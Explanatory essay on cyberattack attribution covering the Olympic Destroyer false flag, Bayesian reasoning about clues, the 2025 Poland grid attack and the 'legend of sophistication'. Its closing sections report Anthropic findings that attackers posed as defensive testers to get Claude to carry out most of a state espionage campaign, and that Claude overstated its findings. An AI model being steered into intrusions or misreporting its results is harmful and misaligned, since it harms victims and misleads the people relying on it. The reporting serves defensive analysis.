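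On 19 October 2020 the American and British governments officially accused Russia of the attack. The US charges over NotPetya also covered the Olympic attack, and the six accused GRU officers belonged to Unit 74455, the centre that the anonymous officials had named, which security companies usually call Sandworm. Prosecutors alleged that two of the officers, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, had developed parts of both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. They also alleged that the unit had studied samples of Lazarus malware, including its wipers, in the months before the attack to imitate them. They linked the phishing to the wiper through shared infrastructure, and said the hackers had logged into a server in Moscow after the attack to look for news of its effects.

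If the prosecutors are right, someone studied Lazarus's malware before the attack and then watched the results from Moscow. Evidence of this would identify the copyist, which the header could not do. But the indictment makes these claims without publishing the records behind them, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) notes that the charges are "merely accusations". It also thanks Google, Facebook, Twitter, Cisco and several foreign governments for their help, so some of the detail may come from email and social media accounts, which companies can examine but outside researchers cannot.

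The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) reported that the country's National Cyber Security Centre judged with high confidence that Unit 74455 was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible. The statement gave no technical evidence, which left even less to check. It also said that the GRU had posed as Chinese hackers as well as North Korean ones, whereas the American indictment names only Lazarus. The Chinese resemblances could have been deliberate, but the largest came from Mimikatz, which would have produced the same overlap without any intent to deceive. Moscow has repeatedly denied the allegations, according to The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*.

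The ban on Russians competing under their own flag can't have started the operation, although prosecutors described the campaign as a response to it. The International Olympic Committee imposed the ban on 5 December 2017, but by the prosecutors' own account, preparations for the phishing had begun in early November. Anger over the doping scandal, which was already years old by then, remains a plausible motive.

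The unit also differs from the one Kaspersky's early clues suggested. Sofacy, or APT28, and Sandworm both belong to the GRU, and SecurityWeek notes that people have often taken them for the same group. Mandiant's *APT44* (2024) shows them as separate units, 26165 and 74455. If the charges are right, an analyst who relied on the choice of VPN and hosting company would have identified the right agency but the wrong unit.

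There is good public evidence that somebody forged the header, and fairly good evidence that the people who sent the phishing emails also attacked the Games. The case that those people were GRU officers rests mainly on what governments say, but it is strong because the two governments gave specific and compatible accounts, and the pattern of later phishing fits them. Reference works now treat the attribution as settled. MITRE ATT&CK's *Olympic Destroyer* (2019) attributes the malware to Sandworm, and DomainTools' *Centreon to Exim and Back* (2021) lists Hades, Kaspersky's name for the Olympic attackers, as another name for the same group.

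### How well did the disguise work?

The disguise did not fool specialists for long. Recorded Future suspected a false flag five days after the attack, and American officials were blaming the GRU within about two weeks. Kaspersky presented its proof of the forgery on 8 March, 27 days after the attack and 23 days after it first saw the match. The formal accusation came another two years and seven months later, but governments may delay an accusation for diplomatic or legal reasons, so the delay doesn't show that the false flag worked.

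The forged header may have fooled very few people. Kaspersky believed that nobody had used this clue for attribution before, and it announced the match and the forgery together, so there is little sign that other companies had relied on it. The cruder resemblances probably did more to mislead the public. Grooten (2018) noted in *VB2018 paper*, a post for the security publication Virus Bulletin, that the false flags had sometimes confused attribution and that news outlets had published conflicting stories. The headline of GBHackers' *OlympicDestroyer* named Lazarus as the attacker and was still online in March 2025, more than four years after the indictment.

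It is less clear what the attackers gained by framing North Korea. Kaspersky suggested that they may have been testing how researchers react to planted evidence so they could plant it better next time. SecurityWeek suggested that the motive might have been revenge, since Lazarus had earlier planted clues pointing to Russians when it attacked banks. The only motive given in the indictment is that the attackers wanted to hide who they were.

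The disguise also made more work for the attackers, who had to study another group's malware and remember to forge the header in every copy. Under pressure, they seem to have forgotten one. The copied header gave Kaspersky a reason to examine the wiper's build tools closely.

Cisco Talos warned that a government accused of an attack could deny it by quoting a security company that had been misled by a false clue. Analysts who published too soon would then have helped the attacker. Kaspersky also urged other companies not to rush to attribute attacks in order to promote their business.

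## How can a state be identified when its tools give nothing away?

Kaspersky could expose the Olympic forgery because the attackers had written their own malware and disguised it carelessly. An intruder who uses only copied tools, or programs already on the victim's machines, leaves no custom malware to examine. Investigators then have to rely on the servers the intruder used, the hours they worked, the victims they chose and what they did once inside. Some of these clues are much easier to fake than others, and even one that is hard to fake may fit both a state and a criminal group.

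### What each clue would cost to fake

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides an investigation into three levels: how the attack worked, what kind of operation it was, and who was responsible and why. Investigators usually become less confident with each level. Traces on a machine can show how an intruder got in, but investigators have to infer the motive.

A clue is easy to fake if the attacker can change it without changing the operation, and hard to fake if doing so means giving up something the attacker wanted. The table ranks six kinds of evidence roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

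| Evidence | What faking it would take | Why it can mislead even when genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and code | Downloading a common tool or copying published code | Many groups use the same software |
| Working habits | Shifting the hours or planting foreign words, though keeping this up for months is harder | Office hours suggest a time zone, not an employer |
| Infrastructure | Renting a server abroad is easy, but getting onto another group's servers is hard | Groups share hosting companies and sometimes hijack each other's machines |
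| Choice of victims | Attacking places of no interest, or sparing places of real interest | Several states may want the same victims |
| Use of the access | Giving up secrecy to demand money, or giving up money to look like a spy | The pattern may take months to appear |
| Intelligence from outside the victim's network | Deceiving an agency that reads the attackers' messages or has an informant among them | Outsiders usually can't check it |

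Code identifies somebody only if few people have it. Rid and Buchanan give the example of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared important modules that were not widely available. Even private code may lead to a supplier rather than the attacker. FireEye found that suppliers it called digital quartermasters provided the same software to several related hacking groups.

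Some hackers keep regular working hours. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, the indictment described command-and-control arrangements that the hackers had switched off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, in line with business hours in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan consider such patterns easy to fake, although investigators often use them to support a theory they already have. The patterns also can't distinguish a state's hackers from criminals in the same city who keep regular hours. Language is also a weak clue. Kaspersky suspected that native Spanish speakers had written Careto, a spying program it exposed in 2014, because the files contained slang a foreigner would be unlikely to use, but a careful forger could have looked it up.

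The value of a server as evidence depends on how the attackers got it. Rid and Buchanan note that a rented server may lead to registration records at the hosting company, and a server the attackers own may reveal their location. A hijacked server mostly leads to another victim. Attackers tend to reuse servers to save money, which lets investigators link separate operations.

The attack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde in April 2015 left some clues that were easy to fake and others that were harder. The attackers took its channels off the air and posted Islamist messages on its social media accounts as the "CyberCaliphate", a name that anyone who controlled the accounts could have used. FireEye found that the CyberCaliphate's website was in the same block of internet addresses as servers that APT28, the Russian military group, had used before. This would be thin evidence by itself, but investigators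 also found similarities to APT28 in how the attackers had worked.

The choice of victims is harder to disguise than the tools. Rid and Buchanan give the usual rules of thumb: stolen credit cards point to organised criminals, product designs to companies in countries that practise economic espionage, and political or military plans to intelligence agencies. Malware sometimes includes a list of what its owners want. One espionage program that researchers exposed in 2014 searched victims' files for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". A single victim can be misleading, however, because the hackers may only be using it to reach another. In 2011 hackers broke into RSA, a company that makes login security devices, and the same or other hackers reportedly used the stolen information to get into the defence company Lockheed Martin.

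An intruder's use of its access is even harder to fake. A state that wants to pass for a ransomware gang has to demand money, which alerts the victim to the intrusion. MuddyWater exposed its presence this way when it used the Chaos name. A criminal who stayed as quiet as Volt Typhoon would earn nothing. Rid and Buchanan also note that a financial motive is easier to recognise than a political one, so investigators can often rule extortion in or out before they know what else the intruder might want.

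Restraint can also suggest that a state is responsible. Stuxnet checked that it had reached the right equipment before doing damage. Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, thought this looked like the work of a government whose lawyers had reviewed the plan.

### Looking beyond the victim's network

Intelligence agencies call the range of sources available to investigators their aperture. Rid and Buchanan think a wide aperture matters most for working out who ordered an attack, since attack code rarely reveals a motive. In the Moonlight Maze case, discovered in 1998, spies had stolen data from the US Defense Department, NASA and several universities. American investigators began with the forensic traces. They then added intercepted communications, human informants, and old aerial and satellite pictures of suspect buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications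 equipment. Together these sources let them attribute the thefts to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

Private researchers can sometimes do this too. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley of the security company CrowdStrike was tracking a hacker who used the name "cpyy". Registration records linked the name to Chen Ping, whose online photo album included a folder named "office". The buildings, military hats and equipment in the pictures led Hartley to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. The tools used in the break-ins could not have led him there. Rid and Buchanan find the case convincing, but they report that staff at FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into online identities.

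Publishing a report can also produce new evidence. The operators of Careto dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's announcement, whereas the Chinese army hackers whom Mandiant exposed in 2013 stopped for 41 days and then resumed at a lower level. Rid and Buchanan suggest that a slow shutdown may mean that a large bureaucracy had to approve it.

In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), a specialist said that very few states could attribute hacking with high confidence, and that doing so might take both intercepted messages and informants. The specialist added that a state might want a capable rival to see through its disguise, as a signal. Most victims have only their own logs, so they need a way to judge how much those logs can prove.

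### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. It starts with the odds that the intruder is a state actor and multiplies them by a ratio:

Odds after the clue = odds before × (how often states leave the clue ÷ how often criminals leave it)

The following figures are invented to show the method. Suppose that states carry out 5% of intrusions at some kind of victim and criminals the other 95%. Investigators find a commodity tool that appears in 40% of state intrusions and 50% of criminal ones. They later establish that the intruder had access for nine months and never tried to make money from it, a pattern found in 70% of state intrusions and 2% of criminal ones. Out of 10,000 intrusions, the numbers would be:

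| | By states | By criminals | Chance that a state did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intrusions | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| With the commodity tool | 200 | 4,750 | about 4% |
| With the tool and nine quiet months | 140 | 95 | about 60% |

Finding the tool lowers the probability that the attacker is a state by only one percentage point, because the ratio of 40 to 50 is close to one. The nine quiet months multiply the odds by 35. An analyst who dismissed the case as criminal because of the tool would have ignored nearly all the evidence.

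The calculation treats the two clues as independent within each group. It assumes that state intruders who use the tool are as likely to stay quiet for nine months as state intruders who don't, and that the same is true of criminals. Real clues often overlap. If the investigators counted "no ransom demand" as a further clue with the same ratio of 35, the probability would rise to 98%, but they would have counted almost the same fact twice.

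The result also depends heavily on the least certain figure, the share of criminal intruders who stay quiet for nine months. If that share were 5% instead of 2%, the probability would fall from 60% to about 37%. It could easily be that high, because criminals sometimes break in, fail to find a buyer for the access and forget about it. The probability also depends on the kind of victim. The same two clues would give a probability of about 22% where states carry out only 1% of intrusions, and about 88% where they carry out 20%.

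The strong clue takes nine months to appear. An investigator who catches the intruder in the first week has only the tool to go on, so the estimate is 4% even if a state is responsible. A state can also avoid leaving the clue, for example by posing as a ransomware gang after a few weeks. In the example, 60 of the 200 state intrusions with the tool don't show the quiet pattern, and neither do 4,655 of the criminal ones, so an intruder who uses the tool but doesn't show the pattern has only a little over a 1% chance of working for a state.

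### What a forged fingerprint does to the odds

Investigators sometimes find a technical trace that seems to belong to one group, as the Rich header seemed to belong to Lazarus. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a group carries out 2% of intrusions and leaves a particular fingerprint in 90% of them, while other attackers copy it in 1% of theirs. Out of 10,000 intrusions, 180 would have the genuine fingerprint and 98 would have a copy. If an intrusion had the fingerprint, the chance that the group was responsible would be about 65%.

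The group nearly always leaves the trace and almost nobody copies it, but the probability is still this low because there are so many other attackers that even rare copying adds up. If the group left the trace in every attack, the probability would rise only to 67%, whereas if the copying rate fell to 0.1%, the probability would rise to about 95%. Analysts therefore need to ask how many other people could have produced the trace, and publishing a description of it increases that number.

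An average copying rate can also be misleading, because forgers have little reason to frame somebody for an ordinary theft and more reason when they attack a prominent target. A single fingerprint may therefore be least reliable in the cases where a government most wants an answer. If the copying rate in prominent cases were 10%, the same fingerprint would mean only about a 16% chance that the group did it.

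### Testing attribution when the answer is known

Investigators rarely learn for certain whether they blamed the right attacker. A hacking contest avoids this problem, because the organisers know which team launched each attack. *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2015) used recordings from the 2013 contest at DEF CON, an annual hackers' conference. Twenty teams each defended a small network while attacking the others, and the recordings contained about 10 million attacks.

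For each attack, the researchers recorded the target, the time, the service under attack and a statistical profile of the code delivered (the payload). They trained several programs to identify the attacker, using the first 90% of the attacks on each team, and tested them on the last 10%. The best program, a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision rules, was right 37% of the time on average. The others were right 26% to 31% of the time, and random guessing among the 19 possible attackers would have been right about 5% of the time.

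Most of the errors involved payloads that several teams had used against the same target. Nunes and colleagues call this deception, but a team that reused a rival's payload may have just wanted one that worked. These payloads made up just under 35% of the distinct attacks, but teams launched them so often that reuse by teams other than the first user made up almost 90% of all attacks.

The researchers tried to reduce the confusion by removing some of the training data. Keeping only the three most frequent users of each payload raised average accuracy to 42%, but keeping only the team that had used it first lowered accuracy to 34%, so information about who copies whom was useful. The effect of keeping the top three users varied by target, raising accuracy from 41% to 68% for attacks on one team and cutting it from 48% to 16% for attacks on another.

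The contest was easier than real attribution in that the attacker had to be one of 19 known teams, but harder in that the programs had little to go on except the payload and its timing. They could not examine months of activity inside a network or infer a motive from a team's choice of victim, since every team was trying to beat all the others. The programs did far better than guessing but were still wrong more often than right. Their 42% accuracy is best read as a measure of how well tools alone can identify an attacker when everyone copies everyone else.

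Other researchers want to automate the comparison of attackers' methods as well as their code. Rani, Saha and Shukla (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution*, review programs that match an attack's malware, servers and techniques with records of earlier attacks. They expect automation to be faster than human analysts and less prone to error and bias. Rid and Buchanan argued ten years earlier that no technical routine could fully automate attribution, which depends on judgement and on questions that vary from case to case.

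Outside a contest, a program that attributes attacks usually learns from cases that human analysts have already attributed, so its accuracy measures how often its answers match theirs. If the analysts accepted a forged clue, the program will learn to make the same mistake, so automation may repeat their biases more consistently instead of removing them.

Techniques are also less distinctive than they look in hindsight. Rani and colleagues count the SolarWinds attackers' months of stealth and use of legitimate accounts among the clues that pointed to APT29, but Volt Typhoon, which works for China, behaved the same way. Such behaviour may be good evidence that a state is involved but poor evidence of which one. The SolarWinds investigators could also draw on similarities in the code, the servers and a list of victims that suited an intelligence agency.

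### Who attacked Poland's power grid?

Even when an attack is well documented, experts can agree on the state behind it but disagree about the group. In Poland on 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people (The Hacker News, 2026). They damaged control equipment at the farms, which cut the link with the grid operators, and tried to destroy data elsewhere with two new wipers, DynoWiper and LazyWiper. The attack caused no widespread disruption.

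CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, based the attribution in its January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report* mainly on the attackers' infrastructure. The attackers had worked through hijacked servers and Cisco routers. CERT Polska used commercial records of internet traffic to find more machines with nearly identical characteristics, and consulted private intelligence companies about how those machines communicated. The pattern largely matched a network that Cisco and the FBI had already described, which belonged to a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and others call Berserk Bear. Analysts link the group to Centre 16 of Russia's FSB.

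ESET, whose software had blocked DynoWiper at a Polish energy company, disagreed and attributed the wiper with medium confidence to Sandworm, the Russian military unit accused of the Olympic attack. The attackers had spread the wiper through Group Policy, a Windows feature that administrators use to change settings on every machine in a network, as Sandworm often does. DynoWiper resembled a wiper that Sandworm had used in Ukraine, with similar rules for which folders to skip and separate routines for small and large files. Sandworm also had a history of attacking energy companies, and ESET knew of no other recently active group that had used wipers in the European Union.

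Dragos, the control-system security company that had worked with the Littleton utility, gave a third opinion. Its *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the attack with moderate confidence to ELECTRUM, Dragos' own label for a group that overlaps with Sandworm. Dragos was helping respond to the attack, so it had direct evidence. But if Dragos and ESET both relied on the resemblance to earlier Sandworm attacks, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

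CERT Polska had noticed the same resemblances but gave them less weight. It judged the similarity between DynoWiper and Sandworm's wipers too low to establish a connection. The script spread the wiper through Group Policy, a familiar Sandworm technique, but shared no source code with the group's known scripts, and ESET agreed that the code was not strongly similar. Any intruder who controls a Windows network can use Group Policy, so copying the technique would take much less effort than gaining access to another group's network of hijacked routers.

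CERT Polska concluded that a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, had probably written most of the LazyWiper script, and that the script contained nothing distinctive enough for attribution. Investigators have long relied on programmers' personal habits to identify who wrote a piece of malware, and those habits may not appear in code written by AI.

ESET's best argument was that Static Tundra was known for espionage, and CERT Polska acknowledged that nobody had publicly described a destructive attack by the group before. That history makes the group a less likely suspect at the start, but it could have been given new orders. ESET also listed evidence against its own conclusion. Sandworm had usually hidden its work in Poland, either by spying quietly or by passing off a wiper as ransomware, and the attackers did neither here.

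The two groups might have cooperated. ESET could not see how the attackers first got in, and suggested that another group might have done the early work and then passed its access to Sandworm. ESET had confirmed such handovers in Ukraine in 2025. CERT Polska's evidence makes a handover less likely in Poland, because it linked the Static Tundra network to several stages of the attack, including the first access, the theft of data and the connections used to deploy the wiper. Still, one Russian agency could have lent its network to another, and CERT Polska said it could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

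CERT Polska and ESET both found that the attackers had used a server that, according to ESET, belonged to a children's programming school in Vladivostok. The server's Russian address is weak evidence against Russia because the attackers had probably hijacked the machine, which hackers from any country could have done. CERT Polska instead based its case on a pattern across many machines and how they communicated.

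According to the Polish article *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*, ESET still named Sandworm with moderate confidence in a later report on the period up to March 2026. SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026) reported that Britain and the European Union formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16 in July 2026. That supports CERT Polska's view, and would support it more strongly if the governments had their own intelligence and weren't relying only on the Polish findings. The infrastructure evidence and the governments' accusation make Centre 16 the better-supported answer, although Sandworm may still have had some part in the attack.

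All sides blamed Russia but disagreed about which of its agencies did it. That difference matters little to a plant operator deciding how worried to be. It matters more to a government choosing whom to sanction, or to defenders who want to know which routers and login methods the attackers will probably use next.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on a smaller heating plant, serving about 50,000 people, where a steam turbine stopped the same morning as the other attacks. Maintenance was under way, so the owner assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the failure only for information. Because CERT Polska knew about the others, it investigated.

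Investigators took more than three months to reconstruct the route. The attackers had got in through a wind farm, crossed the grid operator's private mobile network, and logged in to a controller at the plant with its factory password. Afterwards they wrecked the controller and reset the equipment at the wind farm to erase the records. But the mobile router there ran older software that kept a list of logins even after a reset, and the investigators used that list and the phone company's logs to work out what had happened.

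## Does a simple attack mean a weak attacker, or an advanced one a state?

Investigators who can't yet identify an intruder often judge by the intruder's apparent skill, which can mislead them. For decades, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026), they attributed sophisticated operations to states and crude ones to amateurs or petty criminals. But capable groups often hold back their best methods, so a simple attack may come from a strong attacker. People with few resources can also now use AI models to do work that used to take a skilled team, so an advanced attack may not come from a state.

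### TalkTalk and the Equation group

*The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* (2017), a Belfer Center paper by Ben Buchanan, examines the word "sophisticated" by comparing two cases from 2015. Kaspersky exposed a group it called Equation, very probably part of the US National Security Agency, and ranked it among the most sophisticated in the world. The British phone company TalkTalk described a break-in at its mobile sales site as "sophisticated and coordinated", and a later attack as "significant and sustained". Police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. At least one of the break-ins reportedly used SQL injection, an old way of slipping commands to a database through a website, which basic precautions block.

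TalkTalk had reasons to exaggerate its attacker's skill, and so do most victims. Disclosure laws force companies to report that they have lost customers' data, and blaming a brilliant attacker looks better than admitting that they neglected their website. It may also help with an insurance claim. Security companies compete for attention by publicizing the threats they uncover, a practice that some people in the trade mock as "Advanced Persistent Marketing". Public descriptions therefore tend to overrate attackers.

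For a better measure, Buchanan borrowed six components from David Aitel, a former NSA hacker: where the tools come from, how the operators use them, how they communicate over the network, how much they test, how well their access survives attempts to remove it, and how well they keep the operation secret. Buchanan added speed, the number of mistakes and the ambition of the mission. The TalkTalk hackers rank near the bottom on almost all of them. Equation hid code in the built-in software of hard drives, where it survived if the owner wiped the disk. The operators of Project Sauron, a spying toolkit that researchers revealed in 2016, used different servers and techniques for each target and avoided public detection for at least five years.

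The measure grades an operation, as RAND's categories do. A low grade doesn't mean the operation failed, since the TalkTalk hackers got what they wanted. Buchanan also distinguished sophisticated operations from sophisticated actors, because the best hackers often choose simple operations.

### Why capable groups hold back

The Defense Science Board observed in 2013 that high-tier attackers use the lowest-level method that will do the job. Buchanan called this the "conservation of sophistication" and gave reasons for it. Public tools save the work of writing new ones, are often already familiar to operators, and make attribution harder. They also limit the damage if the group is caught, because custom code found in one network can lead investigators to every other network where it runs. Equation lost many operations at once this way.

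Even the richest agency has to choose where to put its effort. Stuxnet's makers reportedly built an extensive test site but took less trouble to hide the code, which outsiders were later able to discuss at length.

Buchanan's best evidence is the hard-drive code. Equation ran operations all over the world, yet researchers believe it used this method only five times, apparently on its most important targets. This is one method from one group, and researchers could count only the uses they found. Buchanan also conceded in a note that states sometimes use whatever is ready, even when it is more than the job needs, and that outsiders can seldom tell when this happens. Still, he thought the pattern strong enough to support a firm rule that analysts should never conclude an attacker lacks sophistication just because it used public tools or common techniques.

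### What a successful break-in proves

Suppose every intruder has a capacity, *c*, every target has a requirement, *d*, and an intruder gets in only if *c* is at least *d*. Suppose also that intruders never do more than the target requires. The analyst then sees an attack of level *d*, whatever the intruder's capacity. A successful attack proves that *c* is at least *d*, but it puts no upper limit on *c*.

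Take 100 intruders, with invented numbers: 80 have capacity 2, 15 have capacity 3 and 5 have capacity 4.

| Target requires | Intruders who get in | Level the analyst sees | Intruders stronger than they look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Against the easiest target, all 100 intruders look like level 2, and an analyst who takes that at face value misjudges the 20 who are stronger. The attack's level shows only how hard the target was to break into. The chance that a given intruder is stronger than level 2 is 20% before the attack and still 20% after it.

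That figure depends on who is interested in the target. If the target held something that governments wanted, and the 100 intruders were 40 at capacity 2, 30 at capacity 3 and 30 at capacity 4, the analyst would misjudge 60 of them, even though the logs would look the same.

Buchanan's note about overkill is a reason to relax the assumption that everybody holds back. If some of the 20 stronger intruders in the first group of 100 use their better methods on the easy target, they reveal that they are stronger.

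| Stronger intruders who hold back | Attacks that look like level 2 | Share of these by stronger intruders |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 15 | 95 | about 16% |
| 10 | 90 | about 11% |
| 5 | 85 | about 6% |

A simple attack is therefore some evidence of a weak attacker, but only to the extent that strong attackers don't hold back. How often they hold back is hard to establish. Di Tizio and colleagues' finding of a preference for already public flaws points towards the upper rows of the table, but nobody outside a hacking group knows what it had in reserve.

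A failed attack shows the limit of an attacker's abilities only if the attacker kept escalating until it ran out of methods. A state group that tries a few known flaws and leaves may have nothing better, or may have decided that the victim wasn't worth using a zero-day on.

### Does skill show in stealth, planning and patience?

A defender of the old habit could accept all this and answer that analysts should have been judging attackers by their behaviour, not their tools. A strong group may download its software from the same sites as everyone else, but it will still plan better, hide better and wait longer. *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* (Porter, 2016) similarly recommends that analysts trying to expose disguised state campaigns focus on the size and organisational strength an operation requires.

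Volt Typhoon best supports this reply because its planning and patience showed that it was a serious adversary, even though its tools did not.

The reply is partly right. Suppose that, among the same invented intruders, 12 of the 20 stronger ones and 4 of the 80 weaker ones show real patience and stealth. Of the 16 who show these traits, 12 are stronger than their tools suggest, so noticing the traits raises the probability that an intruder is strong from 20% to 75%. But 8 of the 84 who don't show them are also strong, so not seeing the traits lowers the probability only to about 10%.

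Those eight probably exist because stealth and planning also take effort, and a group that conserves its tools will conserve that effort too. It has little reason to hide its movements in a network whose owner keeps no logs. The record may also understate stealth, because the better an intruder hides, the less evidence of hiding the victim will find.

Speed and patience are also conflicting signs of skill. The Cipher Brief's *Mitigating “The Legend of Sophistication” in Cyber Operations*, Buchanan's shorter version of his argument, treats speed as a sign of skill because every extra day gives defenders another chance to react. Volt Typhoon, however, waited for years. A skilled group might do both, getting in quickly and then waiting, but an analyst who counts both fast and slow intruders as skilled can't use speed to judge skill.

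Mistakes are a more promising sign of a weak attacker, though states make plenty of them. Buchanan's example of a clumsy operation is the 2014 attack on the Sands casino company, where the intruders wiped many computers but didn't know the network well enough to spread their code further. The Bloomberg story he cites blamed Iranian hackers. The Russian officers accused of the Olympic attack apparently forgot to forge one of their files, and Rapid7 thought a beginner had written the backdoor it linked to Iran's intelligence ministry.

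Porter's test, the size of the organisation, was probably the hardest to fool when he proposed it. A campaign against dozens of victims at once took dozens of people, and few criminal gangs could pay that many. In 2026 such a campaign may need very few.

### What Anthropic found in 832 banned accounts

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has an unusual view of attackers because some of them ask Claude for help. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to techniques in MITRE's catalogue, and found that the median account had used Claude for 16 of them. They write that five years earlier, such a range might have signalled a mature and well-funded operation.

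They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm the user was after, and the actual or potential damage. Conventional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in any of them makes the whole risk zero. Anthropic chose addition because it wanted to catch people early, and someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a score above zero.

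The risk score includes the user's technical skill. When the researchers removed skill from the score, skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the remaining score, accounting for roughly 8% of its variation. Removing skill also left the six riskiest accounts in the same order. The number of techniques had a similar correlation with the risk score, at 0.27.

What users did with Claude was more informative. Most wanted help with preparation, and 69% used it to develop attack tools, mainly malware. Only 54 used it for moving between machines inside a victim's network. They averaged a risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique predicted risk as well.

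These figures are weaker evidence about attackers in general than they first appear. Guru and colleagues say the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will work. Because the score rises with dependence on the model, an expert who needs little help may score lower than a beginner who needs a lot, which would weaken the link between skill and risk even if experts did more damage. Anthropic could also include only accounts it had caught and could describe in enough detail. A careful attacker who divided the work among several companies' models would be less likely to appear.

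The study also ranks accounts by risk and doesn't compare states with criminals. The correlation of 0.28 supports the claim that an attacker's technical skill is a poor guide to how much dangerous help Claude gave, but it can't show that skill no longer separates states from everyone else.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this. They also saw more low- and mid-skilled users asking for help with live break-ins, which had earlier been limited to a much smaller group.

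### A state campaign with open-source tools

One group in the study reached the maximum score of 100. Anthropic calls it GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group") and attributes it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in September 2025. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

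The operators picked the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Their software then split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate individually. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

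The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source programs for testing security, such as network scanners and password crackers, and most of its own programming went into connecting them to Claude. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques used by the group. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. An analyst who ranked attackers by their software or range of techniques would have put this state group in the middle.

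Claude's errors could have made the group look even less skilled. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. If the software tried such passwords on a victim's systems, the victim would have seen repeated failed logins and might reasonably have thought the intruder was careless. On Buchanan's measures, GTG-1002 would score poorly for tools and perhaps for mistakes, but very well for speed and scope.

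The report annoyed some specialists. Bruce Schneier reposted Anthropic's summary in Schneier on Security's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), where one commenter said critics had accused Anthropic of "marketing hype". Another summarised a sceptical blog post as a request for artefacts that defenders could use to find the attack on their own networks. This second commenter replied that artefacts might matter less when nearly all the tools were public, and cited the security researcher Marcus Hutchins's view that most organisations simply need better basic defences.

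The critics had a point that Anthropic's claims were hard to check. The addresses of the group's servers might have helped other companies find victims and test the claim that China was responsible, though a scanner's fingerprint would have matched thousands of innocent users. Anthropic published neither the addresses nor its reasons for blaming the Chinese state. MITRE's entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, is a little more cautious, describing a "likely China nexus", but it seems to rely on Anthropic's account for the details. The top risk score doesn't add independent support either, because Anthropic devised the score after investigating the case.

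If Anthropic identified the sponsor correctly, the campaign is an extreme case of the conservation Buchanan describes. It also undermines Porter's advice, because the operators did perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the work and still produced as much activity as a much larger team.

### Students, criminals and a lone activist

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. It based this on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, four of which show the range.

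| Anthropic's name | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | What they managed |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | A Russian-speaking operator whose methods fit Russian state espionage | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe; AI agents rebuilt the malware whenever security products detected it |
| GTG-50014 | Criminals, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion gang | In one break-in, went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours |
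| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations; one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, partly with a flaw that nobody had documented before |

The undergraduates were studying at a university in Hunan province. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Their group set up AI agents that took apart the software of security products and network appliances and proposed possible flaws. The agents then wrote attack code, tested it on copies of the products in a lab, and revised it until it worked. They kept notes between sessions, so the research could continue while the students were away. The group also broke into an education company and took hundreds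 of megabytes of students' personal data, and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

A few years ago, an analyst who saw an attacker with a steady supply of previously unknown flaws scan foreign governments and work around the clock would have suspected a state with a large staff.

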